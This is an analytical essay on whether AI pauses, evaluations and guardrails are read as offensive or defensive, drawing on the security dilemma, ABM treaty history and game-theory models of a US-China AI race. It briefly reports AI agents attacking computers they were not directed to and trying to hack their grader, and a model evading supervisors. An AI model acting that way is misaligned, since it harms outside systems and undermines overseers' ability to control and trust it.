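# How publics and officials interpret AI safety measures as offensive or defensive

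## When does a safety measure look like a threat?

An AI safety measure is a step that a company or government takes to reduce the harm artificial intelligence might do. One kind is the pause, a temporary stop to the training, testing or release of AI models. For example, a company that finds its newest model has been evading its supervisors might halt training for a month while engineers look for the cause. Another kind is the capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do, especially whether it can do something dangerous. A government institute might ask a model to plan the steps for growing a virus and have virologists mark the answers. A third kind is the guardrail, a limit on what a model will do or how people may use it. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent has a guardrail. Restricted release, which means giving a model only to selected users, is also a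 guardrail. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) cites the language model GPT-4, which OpenAI at first opened only to approved developers, as an example of tightly controlled distribution.

AI companies take many safety measures themselves because they train the models, but governments also run their own tests and can require companies to act. Observers see a measure as defensive if they think it is meant to prevent harm without seeking gain at anyone's expense, and as offensive if they think it is meant to weaken, exclude or overtake others. A rival government asks whether the developer is holding back or getting ahead. The developer's own government may worry that the company is giving up a national lead. Members of the public mostly have to rely on what companies and officials tell them.

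A safety measure often serves both defense and offense. A laboratory that tests whether its model can break into a power company's network learns both how dangerous the model is and how well it would work as a weapon. The September 2026 dispute over American calls to slow AI down is an example of a kind of dispute that is much older than AI. International relations scholars have a theory of such disputes.

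### The security dilemma

The American political scientist John Herz gave the problem its name in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He argued that when groups live side by side with no authority above them, each has to worry about attack by the others. Each gathers power to protect itself, which makes the others less secure, so they gather power too, even if nobody wants a war.

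Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. Putting bars on the windows of a house alarms only burglars, but states have few protective measures like this. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid any coast and cut off any colony, whatever the British intended.

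The problem gets worse when a government cannot imagine how it looks to others. In Senate hearings on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Senator Tom Connally agreed that only a country planning aggression had reason to fear the alliance. Jervis explained that a government that reasons this way assumes the other side knows it means no harm, and so takes any objection as a sign of hostile plans. A government that thinks its AI safety measures are obviously harmless can draw the same conclusion about a rival that protests. Jervis also described the opposite mistake, made by British leaders in the 1930s, who took Hitler for a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War.

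In Jervis's account, the strength of the dilemma depends on two variables, which together give four cases. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. The second is whether an observer can tell offensive weapons and policies from defensive ones.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
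|---|---|---|
| **The two look alike** | Doubly dangerous | A dilemma, but states may find compatible policies |
| **The two look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; others get warning | Doubly stable |

When attack has the advantage and offensive and defensive postures look alike, a peaceful state buys the same weapons as an aggressor and has the same reason to strike first. Jervis thought Europe before 1914 came close to this. When defence has the advantage but the postures still look alike, an extra army division adds more to its owner's safety than it takes from the neighbour's, so governments can safely take longer to react. He thought most periods of history resembled this case.

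When offensive and defensive arms look different, a peaceful state can show its intentions by not buying offensive ones, even if attack is easier than defence. Other states also get warning when one starts buying offensive arms. A frightened government may still decide to attack first, and that temptation disappears only if defence is also stronger than attack.

Jervis argued that Europe could have lived in the safest of these worlds in 1914 if its leaders had understood their own technology. Trenches and machine guns favoured the defender, but the leaders had concluded from Bismarck's short wars, with their limited losses, that attack would win. They planned accordingly, and their false belief about the balance between attack and defence drove them to war.

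Offensive and defensive measures are hard to tell apart. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga, who took part in the disarmament talks between the world wars, thought that a weapon's character depended on "which end of it you are looking at". Jervis took a less extreme view, since a fixed fortification cannot occupy territory. But defenses can also protect a country while it threatens others, just as a bulletproof vest can protect a criminal. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would rethink their foreign policies, because France could no longer invade Germany to help them.

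### Missile defence and the 1972 treaty

Nuclear strategists faced a clearer case of the same problem. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system can threaten another country even though it only shoots down incoming missiles. Suppose two countries each have enough missiles to destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. Neither attacks, because the victim would retaliate. If one builds an ABM system, it could strike first, destroy most of the other's missiles on the ground, and shoot down the few launched in retaliation. The other country would lose the threat that kept it safe, even if the system could not stop a full salvo. Jervis concluded that, in the context of deterrence, weapons that protect a population count as offensive.

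Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, applied this logic to his own country's plans. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he advised that the Soviet Union "would be forced to react" to an American anti-missile system by adding offensive missiles, which would leave Americans no safer than before. He repeated the warning about a "heavy" system in a September 1967 speech, although the same speech announced an American deployment (University of Toronto Libraries, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*).

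The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the argument. In February 1967 he told British ministers in London that a country which built missile defences and added no offensive weapons was concerning itself with defence, according to American notes taken from a British record (U.S. Department of State, *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs*, 1967). He called it "obscurantism and misanthropy" to prefer offensive missiles because they were cheaper, but he said he fully understood how one side's defences could spur the other to build more missiles. In June, McNamara tried again over lunch at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. The National Security Archive (2021), a publisher of declassified documents, describes Kosygin as bemused. The official American account, Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*, reports that Kosygin told President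 Johnson that morning that offensive weapons, far more than ABMs, were the cause of tension in the world. At lunch he answered McNamara that he would agree only if the two countries considered offensive and defensive arms together.

Five years later his government signed a treaty that limited ABMs. Under the terms in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, neither country could defend its whole territory. Each could protect its capital and one missile field, at least 1,300 kilometres apart, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. The two governments later cut the allowance to a single site. New early-warning radars had to stand at the edge of the country and face outward, so that they could not help to defend the interior. According to the official summary, the purpose was to leave each side's retaliatory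 missiles able to get through.

The radar rule bears directly on Jervis's second variable. A large radar can warn of an attack or guide interceptors, and it is hard to see which purpose it serves. The negotiators therefore based the rule on the radar's location, which is easy to see, and left each side to check compliance by its own "national technical means", which include satellites.

On 13 December 2001, George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (Wikipedia, *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*). Russia called the move a mistake but said it did not feel threatened (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017). China objected more strongly to Golden Dome, Donald Trump's plan for a missile shield over the United States. In May 2025, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said the project had a "strong offensive nature" because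 it would put interceptors in orbit and so add to America's means of fighting in space.

Officials can recognize that their own country's shield looks threatening to a rival. McNamara spent 1967 explaining why a large American shield would alarm Moscow. Kosygin, whose country was already deploying a system, and Mao Ning both fit a different pattern, in which governments call their own shields defensive and other countries' offensive.

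### Where AI falls in Jervis's scheme

Offensive and defensive uses of AI seem hard for observers to tell apart. Corsi and colleagues describe advanced AI systems as inherently dual-use. The pattern recognition that detects intruders in a computer network can also help them avoid detection, and AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, could help design medicines or harmful biological agents. The same chips can train a translation model or a military one, and the same laboratory may train both.

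AI safety measures are ambiguous in the same way, and they are harder to verify. In 1972, negotiators could write rules about where a radar stood and which way it faced. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but the photograph does not show what the chips are computing, or whether a company that has announced a pause has stopped its training run or moved it to another building. Nor can outsiders use the guardrails on the public version of a model to judge the version that the developer keeps for itself or lends to its government. Costly signals therefore matter a great deal. These are actions that a state with worse intentions would lose too much by faking.

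It is less clear whether offense or defense has the advantage. Corsi and colleagues think that offensive uses of AI are often easier, because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than defending everything, but they stress that the balance can vary by field and that the overall picture is contested. They are also writing about harm to society as a whole, and an attacker's advantage in making deepfakes does not show whether AI makes it easier for one state to overpower another.

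AI belongs in the upper row of Jervis's table, where offensive and defensive postures can't be told apart, but nobody has established whether attack or defence has the advantage. The history of 1914 suggests that the true answer may matter less than what governments believe. A government convinced that the first country to build a much more capable system could dictate terms to the rest will behave as if attack had the advantage. It will also care intensely about transitional advantage, the power a state expects to gain before its rivals catch up, and so about who is ahead when a pause begins. Jervis observed that states can wait for clear evidence of hostility if they can survive being cheated, but not if they expect a single mistake to ruin them.

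Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (2025) that all the elements of Herz's dilemma are present between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. No binding treaty governs AI, and each country suspects the other. Citing national security, Washington has tightened its export controls (limits on selling technology such as AI chips abroad), screened foreign investment more strictly and blacklisted Chinese firms. China sees these steps as an effort to contain it and to deny it a legitimate right to technological progress. In Xiao's view, nobody has become safer as a result.

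Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, argues that intentions are hard to verify with AI because the technology is opaque and changes quickly. The American and Chinese governments share many fears about it, including loss of control over military systems, but each first asks whether a proposal for cooperation would help the other side. Xiao also suggests that Western security policymakers think rules and transparency can build trust over time, while Chinese diplomats tend to want trust in place before cooperation starts. If so, a Chinese official could see an American offer of mutual inspection as a request to cooperate before trust exists. Xiao gives no evidence for this generalisation, though, so it would be unwise to rely much on it.

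The larger weakness is that the account is one-sided. In a security dilemma, each side takes precautions out of fear, and those precautions frighten the other. But almost every protective step Xiao lists is American, and China's military rise and industrial plans appear mainly as things that made Washington nervous.

The security dilemma also requires two parties who would both be content with safety. A serious objection is that the American and Chinese governments may understand each other quite well and want incompatible things. Xiao quotes Washington's stated aim of "winning the AI race", which only one side can do. A Chinese official who believes that American chip controls make life harder for Chinese developers is right. In Jervis's Stag Hunt, every hunter prefers to cooperate, and the hunt fails only because each fears that another will leave to chase a rabbit. In his Prisoner's Dilemma,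 each player does best by cheating while the other cooperates. If the trouble over AI is a Stag Hunt, better information should calm it. If leading in AI is a prize in itself, the trouble is closer to a Prisoner's Dilemma. Reassurance will then do little, and only an agreement that each side can check and safely keep will help.

Both explanations can be true. Historians have long argued over whether Germany went to war in 1914 to become a world power or to protect its position. Jervis thought the question partly misleading, because German leaders saw war as the best route to both. A lead in AI can also serve both aims. Xiao's argument explains how a government that sincerely wants safety could still read a rival's pause as hostile, but it does not show that this reading would be wrong.

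### What counts as evidence of a reading

A government's statements are an uncertain guide to its beliefs, which nobody can observe directly. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, defended missile shields and told Lyndon Johnson that talks on cutting military budgets would be only academic while the Vietnam War went on. That August the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, hinted to an American official that Moscow had been debating anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) at length and that opponents of an agreement had plenty of technical arguments (National Security Archive, 1967). In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty. Kosygin may have changed his mind, lost an argument at home, or been holding out for better terms from the start.

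A government could always be calling a safety measure a threat without believing it, and Jervis's analysis shows why. A state that reveals how much it would gain from cooperation invites the other to demand more in return. A government that would like a rival to pause its AI training therefore has a reason to denounce the pause as a trick, at least until it has seen what else the rival will offer.

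A government's actions are the best evidence of what it believes, especially when they require a sacrifice. If it responds to a rival's pause by stopping its own training runs or doubling its order for chips, it stands to lose something if it has misread the pause. Observers can still misinterpret such actions, since a state may arm heavily out of fear as well as ambition.

Official statements are authoritative about a government's position, which its diplomats then have to defend, but they are much weaker evidence of what it believes. Comparing them with the government's conduct also helps. *Golden Dome for America*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that China accused the American shield of violating the Outer Space Treaty, though China had itself tested an orbital bombardment capability that could violate the treaty if ever used.

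Scholars close to a government rank third as evidence of what it believes. They explain their reasoning more than a spokesperson does, and CSIS rightly treats the Chinese ministry's complaint about Golden Dome separately from the views of Chinese experts, who see the plan as a more aggressive break with earlier American policy. Outsiders seldom know whether the leadership agrees with these scholars, and the same is true of Xiao's essays. State media rank lower still. An editorial can show what the authorities want an audience to hear, but it doesn't commit any ministry to a position.

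Surveys are most useful for studying publics, for whom there is often no other evidence, and least useful for studying governments. A member of the public who calls an American pause a trick has no negotiating advantage to gain by saying so, but may never have thought about the matter before being asked. Surveys of officials are harder to assess because officials know more but also have more reason to be careful about what they say.

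## Why does it matter who is ahead when a pause begins?

A government that expects a large transitional advantage, the relative power it would gain before its rivals catch up, will see a pause as a large sacrifice. Its rival may welcome the pause, or may suspect that the leader has found a way to stop without giving anything up.

To form this expectation, officials have to guess how far ahead the leader is, whether the gap will widen or close, how much military and economic power a month's lead brings, and what the leader would do with that power. They can get any of these wrong, and officials in two countries can be wrong in opposite directions.

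Companies hold most of the lead in AI, but foreign governments may not distinguish a company's lead from its country's. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States might reassure its rivals, cites AlphaGo, a program from Google-owned DeepMind that played the board game Go better than any human. Chinese military researchers connected it with the power of the American state. If officials in Beijing think the same way, they will treat a pause by one American company as a move by the United States and judge it by how it affects the American lead.

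### Could a lead in AI be decisive?

Some people think the first state with very capable AI could win a decisive strategic advantage, which Patell and Guest define as the ability to get its way by every lever of power and to keep that position indefinitely. AI systems already help to build better AI systems, so they argue that a lead of a few months could compound until one country has a superintelligence, a system far better than people at nearly every mental task. That system could design new weapons, break into military networks and run influence campaigns abroad. If it could also stop a nuclear-armed rival from retaliating, its owner could dictate terms.

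*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes two well-known versions of the claim that AI could give one side a decisive military advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted an advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". The paper points out that such claims depend on two conditions. The leap in military power has to be sudden, because rivals who see a gradual one coming can build their own systems or sabotage the leader's. The new system also has to defeat nuclear deterrence.

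The political scientist James Fearon doubts that any AI could enable a state to escape nuclear retaliation. He makes his case in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. The state would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at about the same time, and thousands of steps would have to go right without rehearsal. Fearon does not see how even a superintelligence could give the state's leaders a reliable estimate of the odds. The rival could also deploy more decoys and disconnect its command systems from outside networks.

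A perfect missile shield would not be enough either, because the other side could smuggle small bombs into the shielded country's cities or leave them on the seabed near its ports. Russia responded calmly when the United States left the ABM Treaty, but Fearon thinks Russian worries about American missile defence helped lead to Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop. He also doubts that economic growth alone would change much. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

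In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025) argues that capable enemies in ordinary warfare make themselves unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence would sometimes lose. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 was a gamble that quicker French and British generals could have turned into a disaster. An AI might find the best gamble available and could still lose. In Ukraine, each side has answered the other's drones with jamming equipment and netting. Weisiger adds that winning battles does not determine who governs afterwards, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq.

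These arguments are strong against the idea that AI would let one nuclear power conquer another, but weaker against more modest gains. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack on Taiwan. Most countries also have no nuclear weapons to protect them. He admits that he would have no answer to an AI that could brainwash an enemy's commanders, though he thinks such powers fanciful. A permanent and total advantage seems unlikely, but a temporary and partial one is quite plausible, and that is enough to make governments care who is ahead.

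Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection as Fearon, argues that an AI race is most likely to lead to war through a preventive attack, in which a state strikes a rival's AI programme before it matures. Leaders would decide whether to attack based on what they expected the technology to do. Weisiger agrees that military AI will destabilise politics only if leaders believe the stronger claims about it.

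A government can fear a rival without being certain that the rival is a threat. Patell and Guest separate three questions that a rival of the United States would ask: whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use that advantage to threaten the rival's survival. Suppose a Chinese planner puts the chances at 30 per cent, 50 per cent and 20 per cent, each assuming that the answer to the previous question is yes. The combined chance is 3 per cent. If alarming news raises all three figures to 60 per cent, the combined chance rises to about 22 per cent. The planner still thinks the worst outcome is unlikely, but might recommend very different policies.

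### What a pause does to a four-month lead

Suppose, as an invented example, that the leader is four months ahead, meaning the follower needs four months at normal speed to reach the leader's current position. Both normally advance at the same speed. Assume for now that nothing improves during a pause.

| What happens | Lead afterwards | Readings open to the follower | Readings open to the leader's own side |
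|---|---|---|---|
| The leader alone pauses for 3 months | 1 month | Restraint at a real cost, or a show by a country that stays in front | A risk, but an affordable one |
| The leader alone pauses for 5 months | The rival leads by 1 month | A great sacrifice, or a trick, since nobody gives up a lead | A gift to the rival |
| Both pause for the same time | 4 months | An equal sacrifice, or a freeze that keeps the follower behind | A fair deal |
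| Both pause, then chip controls hold the follower to 75% of the leader's speed for 12 months | 7 months | A plan to pull further ahead | A fair pause and a separate security policy |

A leader that pauses alone for three months gives up most of its advantage without losing first place. Amodei's September 2026 proposal to slow down only as far as the American lead allows would also keep the United States in first place. A follower can reasonably see such a measure as defensive because the leader sacrifices some of its advantage, but it can also notice that the leader limited the sacrifice so that it would stay ahead. A five-month pause would put the leader behind, which would be much better evidence of good faith. It would also be much harder to defend at home, where opponents could accuse anyone who had called for the pause of working for the other side.

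The mutual pause leaves the gap unchanged at four months, but each government will compare that result with what it had expected to happen without a pause. Suppose the pause lasts six months. The follower had expected to cut the gap to two months in that time, while the leader had expected to widen it to six. Both now believe that the pause set them back two months and helped the other side, and both are reasoning correctly from their own forecasts. If each had been pessimistic about its own progress, both would have thought the same pause worked in their favor.

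In the last case, the follower makes nine months of progress in a year while the leader makes twelve, so the lead grows by three months. The chip controls would have added the same three months without the pause, so a spokesperson for the leader could truthfully say that the pause treated both sides alike. But the follower is subject to both measures. From its side, the leader asked it to pause and then slowed its progress when it resumed.

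The same pair of policies can also help or hurt the follower depending on whether the controls take effect before, during or after the pause. If the controls were already slowing the follower, a mutual pause would stop them from widening the gap, because neither side would be advancing. The follower could even use the time to build up its own chip industry.

Engineers who have paused a large training run can still look for better methods, collect data and install chips. The lead at the end of a pause therefore equals the lead at the start, plus the leader's progress during the pause, minus the follower's. Suppose the leader starts four months ahead and pauses alone for three months. If it keeps up half its normal rate of progress, its lead falls to two and a half months, rather than the one month that would remain if it made no progress. If both countries pause for six months, but the leader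 keeps up half its normal rate and the follower only a quarter, the lead grows from four months to five and a half. A follower that suspected this would have good grounds to object that a pause of equal length affects the two countries unequally.

A rival could narrow the lead during a pause by copying the leader. Katzke and Futerman warn that it could steal the leader's model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. It could also train its own models on the outputs of the leader's, which engineers call distillation. If copying let the follower progress at half the normal rate during a six-month pause by the leader, the lead would shrink from four months to one. Mueller suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower", letting the Americans reach advanced AI first and then putting it to better use. A government with that plan would worry less about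 a four-month gap, and an American pause would leave it with less to copy.

What the leader has paused also matters. If it stops releasing models but keeps training them, its lead will appear to shrink even though it hasn't. Outsiders who can see only the released models may believe the leader has given up some of its advantage. Those who know that training has continued may decide that the whole pause is a pretence.

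The four months in this example is not a measurement of the American lead over China. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI published an estimate of about four months, but it was for the gap between open models, whose weights anyone can download, and closed models, whose weights developers keep private. A Chinese company can keep its best model closed and an American company can publish an open one, so the estimate does not measure the gap between the two countries.

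Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, both writing in the 2025 collection, also disagree about whether slowing down makes the transition safer. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which states cannot tell how capable their rivals' AI has become, and that a faster and more open race might shorten it. By her argument, a pause could prolong the danger. Brundage thinks speed is the problem, because competition pushes companies and countries to cut corners on safety. A pause would partly address both concerns if each side were open about what it was doing, but without that openness it would do little to address Kreps's.

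### Why a promise may not be enough

The leader could try to reassure its rival by promising not to misuse its lead. Political scientists use the commitment problem to explain why such promises fail. A promise does not reassure if its maker may later have both the power and a reason to break it.

Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist explanations for war* that because war is costly and risky, there is usually some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Rational governments can still fail to reach one for two main reasons. Each may have private information about its strength or resolve and an incentive to bluff, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both reasons to the period before one state builds superintelligence and gives more weight to the second.

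The essay describes two imaginary countries, Strongland and Weakville. Strongland has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war between them. Adding some numbers shows how a bargain can fail. Suppose the countries are dividing something worth 100 this year and another 100 next year. The winner of a war now would take both amounts, and fighting would cost each side 10. Strongland can expect 150 from fighting, which is 80 per cent of 200 minus the cost, and Weakville can expect 30. Both would do better with a deal that gave Strongland 160 and Weakville 40.

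Now suppose that Weakville will be the stronger country next year, with an 80 per cent chance of winning. The most it can hand over this year is 100, so it has to promise Strongland another 60 next year, keeping 40 for itself. But next year Weakville could expect 70 from a war, so it will not settle for 40. Strongland knows this, so the most it can expect from peace is 100 this year and 30 next year, which is less than the 150 it expects from attacking now. It therefore attacks, although both countries would have preferred the deal.

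Strongland has a reason to attack only if the shift in power is large enough. If Weakville's chance of winning rose only to 40 per cent, it could expect 30 from a war next year. Strongland could then hope for as much as 170 from peace, and it would have no reason to attack. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, states that if power shifts far enough and fast enough, the rising side is certain to want to break its promise, so the side that is still strong acts while it can. As Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, the rising state would like to give a guarantee and the declining state would like to accept one, but both know that it would later be worthless.

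In an AI race, the declining state is the one that is secure today but expects its rival's AI to leave it exposed. China could be in this position if its nuclear weapons deter the United States now and its leaders fear that American AI will overcome that deterrent. A mutual pause would delay the shift in power, which would benefit the side that fears it. But if the leader keeps its four-month lead, the same shift may begin again when the pause ends. The leader has a similar worry about pausing alone for too long, since a rival that overtakes it may not feel obliged to slow down in return.

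The severity of the problem depends on how much power AI would transfer and how quickly. Fearon, who helped establish the theory, is among those who doubt that AI will produce such a large shift between nuclear powers. If he is right, states have less reason to strike early, and an imperfect promise may be enough.

Patell and Guest describe two difficulties that make the leader's promises especially hard to believe. The first, which they call the power-shift problem, is that a penalty that would deter the United States today might not deter it once it has a decisive advantage. A fine that seems enormous now could be trivial after an AI-driven economic boom, and a bad reputation matters less to a country that no longer needs others' cooperation. The second is that good behaviour in the meantime is poor evidence of a state's intentions. A state that secretly meant to dominate its rivals would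 want to avoid a preventive war at least as much as a peaceful state would, so it too would promise restraint and wait.

The type-shift problem is that the promiser's aims may change. A president may make a sincere pledge but leave office before anyone can test it. The same leader may also come to want more as more becomes possible, and Patell and Guest cite the saying that absolute power corrupts absolutely. A rival could therefore fear the United States even if it believed everything the American government said about its present intentions.

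They write about American promises because they think the United States is more likely to lead, but their argument applies to any leader. A Chinese government that had overtaken the United States would find it just as hard to prove that it, or its successors, would not exploit the lead. Both difficulties ease if the rival doubts the danger, or if it expects to catch up eventually, since the promise then has to hold only until it does. A government can make its promise more believable, for example by putting up assets it would forfeit if it broke its word, but the more it could gain by cheating, the more it has to put at stake.

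### When mutual restraint is stable

Two studies use game theory to examine whether countries could slow AI development together. The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that takes resources away from safety. The baseline is closer to pacing, or deliberate slowing, than to a full pause.

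The country that reaches AGI first receives a benefit A, and the other receives a smaller benefit B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which represents disasters such as losing control of the system. Katzke and Futerman use simpler payoffs, whose numbers show only how the outcomes rank. The table shows both sets of payoffs from one country's point of view. The two middle columns apply the RAND formulas with invented values of 100 for A, 20 for B and 0.2 for x.

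| What the country and its rival do | RAND formula | With c = 10 | With c = 30 | Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.5A + 0.5B | 60 | 60 | 10 |
| It races, the rival holds back | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 74 | 54 | 2 |
| It holds back, the rival races | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 26 | 6 | 0 |
| Both race | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 50 | 30 | 1 |

When c is 10, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. A country that races earns 74 instead of 60 if its rival holds back, and 50 instead of 26 if its rival also races. Both countries therefore race and earn 50 each, although they would have earned 60 each if both had held back. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and a simple agreement to slow down would collapse.

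When c is 30, a country that cheats on a careful rival gets 54 instead of 60, so neither has a reason to cheat and mutual restraint is stable. Mutual racing is also stable, because a country that expects its rival to race does better by racing too. Abraham and colleagues show that mutual restraint is stable only when c is larger than (0.5 − x)(A − B), the extra benefit a country can expect from racing alone, which is 24 in this example.

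Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence resembles the second game, which they call a trust dilemma and which has the structure of Jervis's Stag Hunt. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage. In that case, they argue, a rival might attack before the system was finished. Losing control of a system able to defeat great powers would be a catastrophe. If its makers kept control, the few people in charge could overthrow their own government. A country that won the race could therefore be much worse off than if there had been no race.

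The disagreement between the two studies depends on whether the danger grows with the prize. In the RAND model, c is independent of A and B, so the prize can be huge and the danger small. Katzke and Futerman claim that the features that would make superintelligence worth racing for also make it dangerous to build. Abraham and colleagues list such a link as a possible extension of the RAND model. If Katzke and Futerman are right, a government cannot consistently believe that the prize is vast and the risk minor, but one that trusts its own engineers may believe both anyway.

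Even where restraint is stable, each country needs some confidence that the other will hold back, and how much it needs depends on the payoffs. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, holding back is the better choice if the chance of the rival doing the same is above one in nine (about 11 per cent). In the RAND example with c at 30, the chance has to be above 80 per cent. Katzke and Futerman can say that inspections need not be perfect because their threshold is low, so their conclusion depends heavily on how bad they think a race would be.

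One of their own examples shows how fragile it is. They imagine an American government that is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control of it. The government also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if America does not, which it considers equally terrible. It goes ahead, although it is 80 per cent confident that China would not build superintelligence if America held back. It would hold back only if it came to think its own project was more dangerous or a Chinese one less likely.

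Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer race, in which AGI might arrive in any round and the countries earn smaller returns in the meantime. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI seems far off and if both countries gain more each round when they both hold back than when they both race. Each can threaten to race permanently if the other cheats. This threat works only if cheating can be detected, and it weakens as AGI gets closer because there may be no later round in which to punish cheating. A pause may therefore be hardest to maintain when the models are most capable.

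The RAND model also assumes that the two governments agree about the benefits and the dangers. If one thinks c is 10 and the other thinks it is 30, the first will race, and the second will race too once it realises this. To avoid a race, both governments therefore have to fear AI, and each has to know that the other does.

Finally, in the model, neither country starts ahead. Suppose instead that the leader has an 80 per cent chance of being first if both hold back and a 90 per cent chance if it races alone, while the follower's chances are 20 per cent if both hold back and 50 per cent if it races alone. With the same values of A and B, racing alone brings the leader an extra 8 and the follower an extra 24. If the danger lowers each country's payoff by 10, the leader would rather keep to a joint slowdown and the follower would rather break it. The leader can then sincerely propose restraint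 because it fears an accident, and the follower can correctly point out that the proposal favours whoever is ahead.

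## How did Beijing and Washington read the 2026 calls to slow down?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of new technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Critics objected that a pause would help China. The Silicon Valley investor Marc Andreessen made a broader version of this argument in an essay against AI safety regulation, calling Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology executives promoted this view. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, for example, Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI ran a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling the new president that America had to win "the AI War". By 2026, anyone who asked American companies to slow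 down had to explain what would happen to their lead over China.

### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense at the time. He said that year's models were too weak to deceive people or attack computer networks in any serious way, so researchers could have learned little from them during a pause. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

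By 12 September 2026, when the essay appeared, two developments had convinced Amodei that AI companies should slow down. The first was that AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and he thought progress had been much faster since about the start of the summer. The second came in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked computers that nobody had told them to attack. They mainly targeted Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and also tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

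He proposed pacing AI rather than halting it. Even an extra year or two, he thought, would greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading AI company gives a team of outside evaluators roughly the access that an employee has, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for its competitors.
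2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Governments would have to help, because some agreements between competitors raise legal problems.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that everyone complies.

China matters to the plan well before the last step. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, a December 2026 essay by GovAI researcher Zilan Qian, quotes the key passage. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead, because if they slowed down more, Chinese projects that had not slowed down would overtake them. He therefore wanted to keep the lead "as large as possible" to give democracies room to slow down.

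To protect the lead, Amodei asked American policymakers not to sell China advanced chips, to crack down on chip smuggling and to prevent companies in authoritarian countries from distilling American models without permission (NDTV, *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*). He also wanted them to stop sales of chipmaking equipment and to restrict Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad (Alina Maria Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

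In the same essay, Amodei wrote that slowing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, describes four levels of agreement he had in mind. The lowest is a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and the highest is a full pause. In between, he suggested a speed limit on AI that improves itself, modeled on SALT, the talks in which Washington and Moscow agreed to cap their long-range missiles.

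Amodei's reasoning connects the slowdown to the restrictions. Suppose American companies are six months ahead. They can then delay by up to six months for safety work without falling behind. If chip controls stretch the lead to nine months, they can delay by up to nine. An American official can take this as a reason to support the controls, while a Chinese official can conclude from the same reasoning that every extra month of American caution requires China to be another month behind.

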